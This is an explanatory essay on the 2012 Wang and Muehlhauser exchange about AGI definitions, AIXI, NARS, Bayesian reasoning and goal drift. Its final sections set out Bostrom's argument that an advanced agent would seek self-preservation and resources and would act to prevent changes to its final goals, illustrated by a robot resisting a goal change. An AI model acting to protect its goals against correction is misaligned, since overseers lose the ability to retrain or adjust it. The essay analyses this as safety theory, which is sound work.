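# Pei Wang's objection to idealized models of AGI, and Luke Muehlhauser's replies

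## The 2012 dialogue and the two kinds of agent it contrasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle many kinds of task, whereas most software handles only one. In April 2012 the AI researcher Pei Wang argued that any real intelligence works with too little knowledge and too little time. He concluded that theories of a perfect, unlimited reasoner don't describe real intelligence, and that safety warnings drawn from those theories don't apply to it. Luke Muehlhauser replied that his warnings are based on what a machine can achieve, so they apply to limited machines too.

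Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. Wang worked at Temple University, edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, and was building his own AI system. They each wrote four messages to the other from 7 to 20 April, and Muehlhauser posted the exchange on the community blog LessWrong as *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012).

Muehlhauser opened with six statements on which he and another AGI researcher, Ben Goertzel, already agreed. According to these, AGI is likely this century, it could threaten humanity's existence or be the best thing that ever happens to us, and a good outcome will take careful effort. Wang had told Muehlhauser privately that he accepted all six, depending on what "AGI" meant. Much of their disagreement came from defining the term differently. Wang meant computer systems that follow roughly the same principles as the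 human mind. He did not expect them to behave like people, since behavior also depends on a body, initial motives and experience. Muehlhauser meant any system that matches or beats humans, in nearly every field, at using resources to reach goals.

Muehlhauser then asked about a recommendation from "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a paper he had written with Anna Salamon. It was fresh: Muehlhauser, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, had linked to a preprint only on 31 March. The two authors wanted the world to speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI capabilities, so that the first superhuman AGI would be a safe one and not just whichever one somebody finished first. On 8 April Wang called this wrong, for four reasons:

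1. The proposal rests on a speculative idea of what AGI will be, one that most AGI researchers do not share and that, in Wang's opinion, nobody will ever build.
2. Only actual AI research can show which kind of AGI will become real, and a ban on research because of imaginary risks harms humanity no less than risky research does.
3. If intelligence is adaptive, a friendly AI will come mainly from good education, and no design can guarantee one, just as parents cannot choose to have a baby who will never become a criminal.
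4. "Friendly AI", the program of Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute to design advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity, has serious conceptual and theoretical problems, and most AGI researchers do not accept it.

Wang's talk of a ban slightly overstates Muehlhauser and Salamon's position, since they had asked for capabilities research to be slowed, not prohibited. His more fundamental complaint, about speculative ideas of AGI, depends on a contrast between two kinds of agent that neither man explained. The disagreement was still unresolved when Muehlhauser let the exchange end with Wang's message of 20 April. Wang wrote that both sides had made their beliefs clear, that further attempts at persuasion would not use their time efficiently, and that readers could now consider the arguments.

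### AIXI, the agent without limits

Wang's example of the wrong kind of AGI was AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is not intelligent at all by Wang's definition, though Hutter says one could call it the most intelligent agent there is.

One is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis $h$ when evidence $e$ arrives:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

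Suppose a drawer holds a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Somebody takes one out without looking, tosses it, and gets heads. Before the toss each coin had probability 1/2. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair one does so half the time, so the probability that this is the two-headed coin rises to 2/3. (A tail would have ruled it out completely.)

The other idea is expected reward, which is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. The chance of heads on the next toss of the same coin is now 5/6, so a bet that pays 3 dollars on heads has an expected reward of 2.50 dollars.

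AIXI puts these together on the largest possible scale. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain, it takes every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, updates the probabilities of all of them as percepts come in, and plans with the resulting mixture. Simple environments start out with more probability than complicated ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces that preference to Ockham, and the refusal to throw away any hypothesis that still fits the evidence to Epicurus. He fits the whole agent into one line, but it is easier to follow in two. The first defines $W$, the total weight of the programs that turn a series of actions into a series of percepts, and the second uses $W$ to choose the next action:

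$$W = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1, \dots, a_m)\,=\,(e_1, \dots, e_m)} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \dots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \; W \cdot (r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. In each cycle the agent acts once and the environment responds once.
- $a_k$ is the action, such as moving a limb. The response consists of an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, say) and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. Together they make the percept $e_k$.
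- $q$ is a program, a string of bits that stands for one way the world might work, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and $U(q, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ is the series of percepts that comes out when it runs $q$ on the agent's actions.
- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of $q$. Each extra bit of length halves it.
- $\sum$ adds over all the alternatives beneath it, $\max$ takes the highest value that any action offers, and $\arg\max$ returns the action itself.

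$W$ is the total weight of the programs that reproduce every percept so far and then go on to produce one particular future. The agent adds up the rewards in that future and multiplies them by $W$. It then works backward from the end of its life. It finds the final action that does best on average over what it might see next, given everything it will have seen by then, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. Each program is deterministic (a noisy world counts as a mixture of deterministic ones), so Bayesian updating eliminates any program that gets one past percept wrong and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged.

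Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$. Dividing each by their total, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has one cycle left and must choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is the true one, and action B gives a reward of 3 if the longer one is. Otherwise the reward is 0. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for B, so the agent chooses A. It would choose B only if B's reward exceeded 4.

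If the agent has two cycles with the same payoffs, the first reward reveals which program is true, whichever action it tries, and the agent can then choose correctly. Starting with A brings 1 + 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 + 3 with probability 0.2, which averages 2.2. Starting with B averages 2.0. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, it could do no better than 1.6, by choosing A twice. The formula alternates between maximizing and summing because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next, which in this case raises the best average by 0.6.

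AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. As Genewein and colleagues point out, it does not collect the highest reward in every world. If the longer program is the true one, for example, the agent with one cycle left picks A and earns nothing.

No computer can run the agent, because it would need to know which programs, out of infinitely many, reproduce its history, and some programs run forever. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) attributes the problem to the lack of a general method for determining whether a given program will halt. Without one, the agent cannot always tell a program that will match the history after another year of running from one that never will. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) restates the agent with weights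 $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of an environment $\nu$. This complexity is essentially the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, and it is also uncomputable.

One can only approach AIXI's choice in the limit, by running more programs for longer, with no general way to know when the answer has stopped changing. Hutter therefore calls AIXI more a theory or definition than an algorithm. He also devised a version that limits the length and running time of programs, but it remained intractable, since there are already more than $10^{30}$ bit strings of length 100. A much rougher approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. So the ideal has been of some use in guiding the design of working systems, though in 2026 Genewein and colleagues still saw a significant gap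 between the theory and AI practice.

### Intelligence with too little knowledge and time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory the procedure needs. A pocket calculator has both for any sum that fits on its display. Wang thinks intelligence is for problems where a system lacks one or both, and he calls the normal condition in those cases the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, or AIKR. It requires a system to be finite, to work in real time, and to be open.

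A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory over any given period, so it has to ration them. Wang grants that every physical machine is finite, but he objects to theoretical models that ignore this limit.

Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, including during old ones, and that an answer loses value the longer it takes. For example, the ideal response to a child in the road is useless to a driver who thinks of it two seconds too late.

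Openness means that a task or piece of information can have any content, as long as it arrives in a form the system can take in. It may even contradict what the system already believes. A hotel receptionist, for example, can at first refuse to deal with a bat in the corridor or a guest whose story conflicts with the booking record, but will soon have to.

Wang says the shortage of knowledge and resources exists when a system begins a task, before anyone knows how it will go, so later success doesn't show that the system had enough of them. He also allows that many tasks are easy, since AIKR describes a system's overall situation and not each task. Under these conditions, a system cannot guarantee that any solution is correct or optimal. Wang's standard is instead relative rationality, which means doing the best that the available knowledge and resources allow, judged by past experience. A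 system that adjusts sensibly to everything it has seen still counts as adaptive, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes matters worse.

AIXI does lack knowledge in the ordinary sense, since it starts out ignorant of its world. But it has unlimited computation, and its environment does not change until AIXI finishes computing. In the toy case above, the agent had determined that exactly two programs fit its history. A system under AIKR would have found a few hypotheses, partially tested some of them, and then had to act.

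Wang's attempt to build such a system is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It applies general inference rules to beliefs, each with a revisable measure of the evidence for it. NARS works on many tasks at once and divides its time among them by priority, so when it is asked the same question twice, it can process it differently and reach a different answer.

The dialogue contains very little criticism of Bayesian reasoning. AIXI comes up only in Wang's message of 10 April, where he says that NARS does not approximate it. In the same message, he remarks in passing that adding probability theory to a design will not guarantee safety, because the conclusions that matter are empirical and no theorem can prove them. Neither man mentions Bayes or spells out the abbreviation AIKR.

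Wang made his case against Bayesian models in his papers. On 8 April he cited one of them to Muehlhauser, *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011). In it he argues that traditional models assume some form of sufficiency of knowledge and resources, and that minor revisions cannot repair them. In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he adds that a limited system need not converge to an unlimited one as its resources grow.

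Muehlhauser never defends AIXI as a blueprint. He mentions "AIXI-like" systems once, to say that his notion of AGI covers both those systems and systems that operate under AIKR.

### Final and instrumental goals

His reply of 19 April depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they serve other goals. Someone might save money to buy a piano because they want to play. Saving is an instrumental goal, since they would no longer have that reason to save if a friend gave them a piano. Playing is a final goal if they want to do it for its own sake. AIXI's final goal is written into its formula as the sum of rewards $r_k + \dots + r_m$, and anything else it pursues is instrumental. For example, Hutter thinks AIXI would probably try to improve itself because improvement would bring more reward.

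Wang sorts goals by origin. Designers implant the initial goals, and the system derives others from earlier goals and its beliefs. "Derived" describes where a goal came from, while "instrumental" describes the agent's present reason for holding it. A goal could begin as a means to some end and persist after losing its connection to that end. Muehlhauser accepted that experience would change an AGI's instrumental goals, and held that an advanced AGI would have reason to protect its final ones. Wang held that experience could change which goals dominate a system's decisions, whatever initial goals its designers gave it.

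## Wang's case that a limited reasoner is not an approximation of an ideal one

Wang's view that experience can reshape an intelligent system comes from his account of what such a system does when it cannot work everything out. He defines intelligence as adaptation under AIKR. His argument depends on the system's knowledge and resources being insufficient, which is a stronger claim than the undisputed one that every real computer is limited. It also depends on the claim that a system built to cope with insufficiency differs in kind from a perfect reasoner with some of its power removed.

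### Why "insufficient" is stronger than "bounded"

A system with limited knowledge and resources can still have enough of both if it only takes on tasks it can handle. A parking-ticket machine has very little memory and one procedure, but that is enough because it responds only to payment. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang says that existing AI systems are generally like this, with knowledge and resources that are limited but sufficient for the goals they attempt. A system under AIKR can't limit its tasks in this way, since it has to accept them whatever their content.

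Wang's example is an algorithm that takes 3 seconds to solve a problem. Stopping it after 2 seconds usually produces no answer, and waiting 4 seconds longer than necessary doesn't improve the answer. The running time depends only on the problem, not on how soon the user needs an answer. A person asked for directions, by contrast, can point down the road at once or give a better answer after some thought. Programs called anytime algorithms also keep improving an answer until someone stops them. Wang regards these as a partial remedy, because they deal with one aspect of the shortage and assume there is enough of everything else.

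A system that cannot refuse tasks has to decide what to neglect. NARS does this with priorities that change as it gains experience. Wang concludes from this, in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, that intelligent problem solving is not computation. In computer science, to compute is to follow a predetermined procedure that turns each input into the right output, which Wang argues presupposes enough knowledge and resources. NARS has fixed inference rules, but it combines them afresh for each problem, depending on what is in its memory and how much time it has.

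Wang accepts that NARS, like any program, ultimately runs on algorithms. Its behavior is also a function of its input if "input" means everything that has ever happened to it, but a question alone does not determine the answer NARS gives.

Finally, Wang argues that a limited system need not converge to an unlimited one as its resources grow. A chess program that examines every line of play to a certain depth will look further ahead if it has more time, and with enough time it would play perfectly. But a program that searches for an apartment and takes the first one under $1,000 a month will only find the same apartment sooner on a faster computer. Its designer may have chosen that rule because time was short, but the program still follows it when time is plentiful.

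So Wang is right that convergence isn't guaranteed, but the chess program shows that it is possible. Whether more resources would bring a particular system closer to the ideal depends on its design.

### Simon, Russell and relative rationality

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon objected to perfect reasoners before Wang did. He used the term "bounded rationality" for choices that do not take into account every consequence or every human value. Wang acknowledges Simon's influence but thinks bounded rationality basically covers only the requirement that a system be finite. Simon's own programs support Wang's view to some extent. The General Problem Solver used rules of thumb to avoid searching every possibility, but it did not work in real time or learn better rules of thumb.

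Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, went further with "bounded optimality". For a particular computer and a known range of situations, the bounded-optimal program is the one that would do best out of all the programs the computer can run. A program that finds a good chess move in a minute can therefore beat one that would find the perfect move in a year. This standard accounts for the time and computation that thinking takes, which AIXI's does not.

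Wang objects that NARS cannot solve problems by picking a program from a given set, since it has to put a solution together under unpredictable time pressure. But in Russell's scheme the engineer picks the program, and the best one might well be one that improvises. Wang's stronger objection is that the environment is open. To determine which program does best on average, the engineer needs a list of possible situations and their probabilities, and under AIKR nobody has a complete list.

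Relative rationality measures a system only against the system's own past experience and resources, so it needs no ideal reasoner as a standard. The disadvantage is that this makes two designs harder to compare. If both adjust sensibly to what they have seen, but one copes much better with what comes next, relative rationality alone gives no reason to rank it higher.

### Legg and Hutter's objection

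Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, rejected the idea of putting resource limits into the definition at all. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a score for any agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. AIXI has the highest possible score. The chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. An agent's score does not depend on how much computation it uses.

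Legg and Hutter call the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every system has them and there is no need to mention them. If they are avoidable, somebody might discover a vastly more powerful way to compute, and it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. Legg and Hutter also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain is smaller. They want efficient algorithms, but they treat efficiency as a separate goal.

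The objection that AIKR is superfluous fails under Wang's definition, which requires a system to manage its own resources and accept tasks it is not ready for. The ticket machine is finite but does neither, so AIKR does distinguish some real machines from others.

The powerful computer is a better example, but it would fail Wang's definition only if it had a perfect procedure, that it had the resources to run, for everything it might face. If its users kept giving it problems too hard for it, it would be working under AIKR again. Wang accepts that a machine with a procedure for everything would need no intelligence, and he thinks it fair that people stop calling a problem "AI" once somebody has reduced it to a routine. The rat does not count against him, since AIKR describes the conditions a system works under and does not rate a system as more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

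Wang answers that all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit, stated or implied, and that people do not usually consider it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. He adds in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that an idealization can omit many details, but not a defining feature of what it describes. These points concern the word "intelligence", so someone could accept them all, call AIXI "optimal" instead of "intelligent", and still expect the same behavior from every machine. Wang says only that Legg and Hutter's definition differs from his own and many others, not that it is wrong.

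His claim that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, whichever deserves the label, does concern behavior. An unlimited reasoner can consider every relevant fact before it answers. A limited one has to leave some out, and which ones it leaves out may depend on what it was doing a moment earlier. The resulting mistakes can lower its score on Legg and Hutter's measure, which applies to any agent, including NARS, whose history determines its next action or the probabilities of its actions. But agent and environment take turns in their framework, so the environment waits while the agent thinks. Two agents that would always choose the same actions therefore get the same score, even if one takes an hour longer to decide.

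Wang also objects that AIXI's actions can change only its rewards and not its environment, because the environment is a fixed probability distribution. This objection fails because the distribution gives the probability of each percept after a particular series of actions, so an agent's actions can change the state of its world even though the laws of that world are fixed. For example, an agent that locks a door will find it locked later.

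### AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits

AIXItl is Hutter's limited version of AIXI. As he explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, it uses only programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each of them for up to $t$ steps per cycle. Each program is a possible way to behave, and it outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. The programs in AIXI's formula instead stand for possible worlds.

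AIXItl first checks every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps a program only if the program is short enough and one of these proofs shows that it never overestimates its reward. In each cycle, AIXItl runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Without the proofs, it could choose an action just because a program greatly overestimated the reward. Hutter shows that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

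AIXItl's time per cycle is of the order of $2^l \cdot t$. If $l$ is 100 bits and $t$ steps take a microsecond, each cycle takes about $4 \times 10^{16}$ years, and checking the proofs beforehand takes far longer. AIXItl is finite, but it doesn't meet AIKR. It cannot respond to a deadline, and it doesn't choose how to divide its time among programs, since it runs all that qualify. Hutter writes that its exhaustive search is inferior to human thinking only in computation time, not in the quality of the outputs. Under AIKR, late answers lose value, so the quality of the outputs can't be separated from computation time.

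Hutter expects AIXItl's behavior to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as its limits increase. So AIXItl, like the chess program, is a limited system that may well approach an ideal. But it does so through an exhaustive search, which a system under AIKR doesn't have the resources to run.

### Bayesian updating and its background

Wang made a related case against Bayesian models long before the dialogue. He presented it in a 1993 conference paper, published online as *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013), and returned to it in *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004). The argument depends on a distinction between the explicit and implicit conditions of a probability.

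In the example of the drawer with a fair coin and a two-headed coin, one toss of heads raised the probability of the two-headed coin to 2/3. "The coin landed heads" is an explicit condition, a statement that already had a probability and that the system now takes to be true. The implicit condition is the background behind the starting probabilities, that the drawer held exactly those two coins and that whoever took one did not look.

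Now suppose somebody mentions that there was a third coin in the drawer, which lands heads three times in four. If each coin was equally likely to be the one taken, the probability that it was the two-headed one should now be 4/9. The system cannot get from 2/3 to 4/9 by Bayesian updating, because none of its hypotheses involves a third coin. Somebody has to start again with a probability of 1/3 for each coin and update on heads again.

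More generally, Wang shows that new evidence must meet three conditions before a system can use it in this way. It must be a plain yes or no, it must concern a statement the system already has, and that statement must have had a probability above zero. Background knowledge need not meet any of these conditions. It can include statistics, for example, or facts about things the system has no name for. Designers can therefore give a Bayesian system initial knowledge that it could not learn later by updating.

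One Bayesian answer is to begin with more hypotheses. If the system had given even a small probability to a drawer with a third coin, it could have updated on the news and reached 4/9 by itself. This works for any possibility the designer thinks of, but the number of probabilities grows quickly. A complete probability distribution over 30 yes-or-no statements takes $2^{30} - 1$ numbers, which is more than a billion. Designers can greatly reduce that number by assuming that most of the statements do not directly affect one another, but those assumptions become part of the background and can be wrong too.

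Another answer is Jeffrey's rule, which handles evidence that is itself uncertain. If experience changes the probability of a statement $A$ to $m$, the new probability of any other statement $x$ is

$$P'(x) = m\,P(x \mid A) + (1 - m)\,P(x \mid \text{not } A)$$

Suppose someone glimpses the first toss of the original two-coin example in bad light and ends up 90 percent sure it was heads. The probability of the two-headed coin becomes 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6. Wang objects that $m$ replaces the earlier probability of $A$, even if a great deal of evidence supported it, whereas people usually adjust an old opinion without abandoning it. A Bayesian can fairly reply that $m$ is meant to be the opinion one holds after weighing the glimpse against everything else, but then someone has to do that weighing before the rule applies. The rule also can't add a new hypothesis, such as a third coin.

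A universal prior like AIXI's covers the most possibilities, since it already includes three-coin drawers and anything else a computer could simulate. But it is uncomputable, and it still has a background, because the length of a program depends on which universal machine runs it. Legg and Hutter admit that a different machine can change which of two agents scores higher. The preference for simple worlds is also disputable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Ockham's razor as a basis for Legg and Hutter's definition.

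Wang's objection therefore holds for a machine that has to revise its own background with limited resources. It has less force against a person who uses Bayesian methods and can build a new model when the old one is wrong, but that person is doing the part of the work that Wang wants a machine to do.

### Measuring evidence with two numbers

If two sources disagree about a probability, the sensible compromise depends on how much evidence each of them has and whether any of it is the same evidence. Wang points out that the two probabilities don't contain this information. His own logic, NAL, therefore attaches two numbers to each belief. If $w$ is the amount of evidence and $w^+$ is the amount in favor, the frequency $f$ and confidence $c$ are

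$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

The constant $k$ determines how quickly confidence grows, and here it is 1. When NARS has to make a decision, it combines the two numbers into an expectation:

$$e = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

Suppose the system has watched ten buses and eight were on time. Then the frequency is $f$ = 0.8, the confidence is $c$ = 10/11 = 0.909, and the expectation is $e$ = 0.909 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.773. The expectation is closer to 0.5 than the frequency is because ten buses are a small sample.

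Now five more buses come and only one is on time, so the total is nine out of fifteen. The frequency falls to 0.6 and the expectation to 0.594, but the confidence rises to 15/16 = 0.938. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, interprets confidence as the relative stability of the frequency, not the probability that the belief is true. One more bus can change the frequency less after fifteen buses than after ten.

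A Bayesian can get the same expectations. Someone who does not know how often buses are on time can spread their belief over all the possible rates from 0 to 1. One family of such spreads, Beta($a$, $b$), has the mean $a/(a+b)$. Each bus that is on time adds 1 to $a$, and each late one adds 1 to $b$. Starting from Beta(1/2, 1/2), the mean after the first ten buses is 8.5/11 = 0.773, and after all fifteen it is 9.5/16 = 0.594. The agreement is exact for any number of buses, as one can see by substituting $f$ and $c$ into the formula for $e$:

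$$e = \frac{w}{w+1}\left(\frac{w^+}{w} - \frac{1}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{w^+ + 1/2}{w + 1}$$

(In 1993 Wang set $k$ to 2, which corresponds to Beta(1, 1), a starting point where every rate is equally likely.)

The spread of the Bayesian's belief also reflects how much evidence there is, since it narrows as the Bayesian observes more buses. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman had made a similar point in the 1980s, proposing that the standard deviation could serve as the second number. Wang replied that if every test of a statement gives the same result, the standard deviation of the results is zero however many tests there are. That is true of the results, but the spread of belief about the underlying rate still narrows with more tests. If the Bayesian starts from Beta(1/2, 1/2) and every bus is on time, the standard deviation of that belief falls from 0.25 after one bus to 0.06 after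 ten. So for simple counts like these, NAL has no advantage in what it can represent.

The real differences appear when a system has many beliefs and little time. NARS can hold two conflicting beliefs about the same statement if they come from different evidence, whereas a Bayesian with one probability distribution cannot give a statement two probabilities at once. In Wang's example, NARS infers from doves and swans that about 90 percent of birds fly, and from penguins that none do. It holds both beliefs until it combines them, when it weights each by its evidence and gets a frequency of 0.6, regardless of which belief came first.

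NARS also has no overall distribution that keeps all its beliefs consistent. It therefore doesn't need a billion numbers for 30 statements, but its beliefs can be inconsistent. Suppose it has separately arrived at an expectation of 0.7 that a bus will be late and 0.5 that the bus will not be late. If it treats these as betting odds, it will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bus is late and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it isn't. It will spend $1.20 and get back only $1 whether or not the bus is late. Bayesians take such guaranteed losses as a reason to demand consistency. Wang replies that NARS tries to reduce inconsistency, but that no system under AIKR can be sure of removing it.

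Rationing attention affects the answer even in the bus example. If a question arrives when NARS has combined only the first ten observations, it will answer 0.773, although the other five are already in its memory. The ideal Bayesian would use all fifteen and answer 0.594. With a little more time NARS would reach that answer too, so in this case it does approximate the ideal. Wang's argument applies when evidence and questions keep arriving faster than the system can process them, and it has to forget some of what it knew to make room. A faster system could process more of them, but it would still never have considered everything.

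## Muehlhauser's replies and the argument over goals and safety

Muehlhauser praised Wang's 2011 paper and never disputed its account of how a limited system has to reason. But he did not think that reasoning this way made such a system any less dangerous.

### Definitions and the ceiling on intelligence

Wang argued that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions fail because they concern systems like AIXI, which is not intelligent by Wang's definition. He also saw no advantage in a broader notion of AGI, because he thought AIXI and NARS differ so much that hardly anything interesting would be true of both.

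Muehlhauser replied that his conclusions did not depend on a narrow notion of AGI. He and Salamon had defined intelligence as an agent's capacity to use resources, such as money or computing power, efficiently to shape the world according to its preferences. A machine under AIKR can have this capacity. He was happy to call the capacity "instrumental rationality" if Wang wanted to keep the word "intelligence" for something else. His definition includes efficiency, and in that respect it is closer to Wang's than to Legg and Hutter's.

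Wang's complaint about broad categories is fair when the question is how to build something. No single manual explains how to repair both bicycles and airliners. But some statements do hold for both, for example that a heavier one does more damage if it hits a wall at the same speed. Muehlhauser intended his claim about danger to be of this kind, so Wang's definition alone cannot refute it. (Muehlhauser's definition can't establish it either. He still had to show that machines under AIKR would pursue goals in the way he feared.)

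Wang had also said that nobody would ever build the kind of AGI Muehlhauser described. Muehlhauser asked why, and whether humans were very close to a natural ceiling on the ability to achieve goals. Wang did not answer in the dialogue, but he did in later work.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, distinguish a system's ability to solve problems, $S(t)$, from the rate at which that ability grows, $S'(t)$, and measure intelligence by the rate. Suppose a fixed program can solve 1,000 kinds of problem and learns nothing, while a learning system can solve 10 and learns 5 more every month. By this measure, the learning system is more intelligent from the first day, though the fixed program will solve more kinds of problem for the next sixteen years.

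They suspect that intelligence has an upper bound not much above the human level. Exceeding it would take a completely different way of thinking that served adaptation better, and they have seen no solid evidence that one exists. Wang took a similar view in 2019. He argued that if intelligence consists of certain principles, a machine that follows them may solve some problems better than people do, but there is no higher level that could be called "superintelligence". He would call beings that work by principles beyond human comprehension "artificial gods".

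However, Wang, Liu and Dougherty put no limit on how far $S(t)$ can grow. Muehlhauser had asked about the ability to achieve goals, so Wang's eventual answer seems to be that humans are not near the ceiling of that ability. Even the proposed bound on intelligence is hard to reconcile with measuring intelligence by $S'(t)$. If somebody moves the learning system to a computer twice as fast and gives it enough to learn from, it might learn ten kinds of problem a month instead of five, with no change in how it thinks.

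Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, take an intermediate position. They accept much of Wang's definition but suggest that success at tasks should count for slightly more, which they think fits the way people speak of animals and human experts.

### How NARS derives goals and loses track of their purpose

Wang's objection about goals is harder to answer. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he explains that if NARS has goal A and believes that B leads to A, it can derive B as a new goal. It does not act on B immediately, because B might ruin something more important. It first adjusts B's desire-value, the frequency and confidence of the statement "B is desired".

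Take an office robot with the original goal of delivering parcels on time. Experience has taught it that time at the charger leads to punctual deliveries, so it derives the goal of being at the charger. Say this provides 4 units of evidence that being there is desirable. The robot also has the goal of keeping the corridor clear, and the charger is in the corridor, which provides 2 units of evidence against. With $k$ = 1 as before, the desire-value is

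$$f = \frac{4}{6} = 0.67, \qquad c = \frac{6}{7} = 0.86$$

and the expectation is 4.5/7 = 0.64. If the robot pursues anything above 0.6, it will go and charge. With 3 units of evidence against, the expectation would have been 4.5/8 = 0.56, and it would have stayed away.

From then on, NARS processes the charging goal independently of the delivery goal. Wang gives two reasons. A system with insufficient resources cannot remember where every goal came from and check the connection each time. A derived goal can also remain useful when its parent goal is inactive. If the robot gave up charging whenever it had no parcels to deliver, it might start the next morning with a flat battery.

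The disadvantage is that the connection can break without the system detecting it. For example, the robot may charge its battery from 90 to 100 percent while an urgent parcel waits. Charging has then become an end in itself and interferes with the deliveries it was supposed to support. Wang calls this goal alienation. He compares its origin to "functional autonomy", a term the psychologist Gordon Allport used in 1937 for human motives that outlive their original purpose. Wang does not consider it purely a defect, since he thinks it also explains why people play games and enjoy music for their own sake.

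Wang concludes that banning goal alienation would mean banning intelligence. A designer could allow only goals that provably agree with the original ones, but Wang says the result would be an ordinary computer that does literally what its users ask. This overlooks designs in between. The robot could check once a day whether charging still improves its deliveries. The check might miss something because it would rely on fallible beliefs, but it would catch some of the drift with little effort. Wang himself says that the system rewards coherent goals and penalizes deviating ones, so his argument rules out guaranteed agreement with the original goals but allows partial correction.

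### Whether an advanced agent would protect its final goals

Muehlhauser's claim that an advanced AGI would protect its final goals came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Muehlhauser first cited Bostrom's paper on 8 April, but Wang could not access it and could only guess that Bostrom had made additional assumptions. Muehlhauser promised to email the paper, but Wang's remaining messages do not mention it.

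Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. These include staying in existence, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources. Keeping one's final goals is another. Suppose the robot expects to deliver 10,000 parcels next year if it still cares about deliveries, and 500 if it comes to care only about charging. It judges both futures by its current goal of delivering parcels, so it has a reason to prevent the change, even though the future robot would be content with a full battery.

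Wang guessed correctly that the argument has assumptions. The agent must already have a final goal that concerns the future, and must not confuse that goal with the means of achieving it. It must foresee that the goal could change and that the change would matter. It must also be able to prevent the change in some way that does less harm than the change would.

None of this requires an ideal agent. Bostrom says that an agent has little reason to remove every inconsistency from its probabilities if it never expects to meet anyone who would exploit them. He also lists situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals, for example to make its promises credible or to save storage. Suppose part of its goal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever affecting a decision, and would then be worth 100 units. That part is worth 0.1 units on average, so if the storage it takes up would be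 worth 1 unit for other uses, the agent does better to delete it.

However, a reason to protect a goal only helps an agent that notices the threat. The robot comes to value charging for its own sake because NARS does not keep track of why it has each goal, not because the robot decides to. Bostrom's argument therefore does not assure us that a modest system like this one will keep its original goals, and Wang is right to that extent.

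But NARS might also come to preserve its goals through its own rule for deriving goals. If the robot learned that it delivers fewer parcels when other goals take over, it would combine this belief with its delivery goal to derive a new goal of keeping deliveries a priority. The new goal could also weaken or become alienated. Still, a system with more knowledge is more likely to discover the problem, and one with more resources can do more about it. This supports Muehlhauser's claim, which was only about advanced AGIs.

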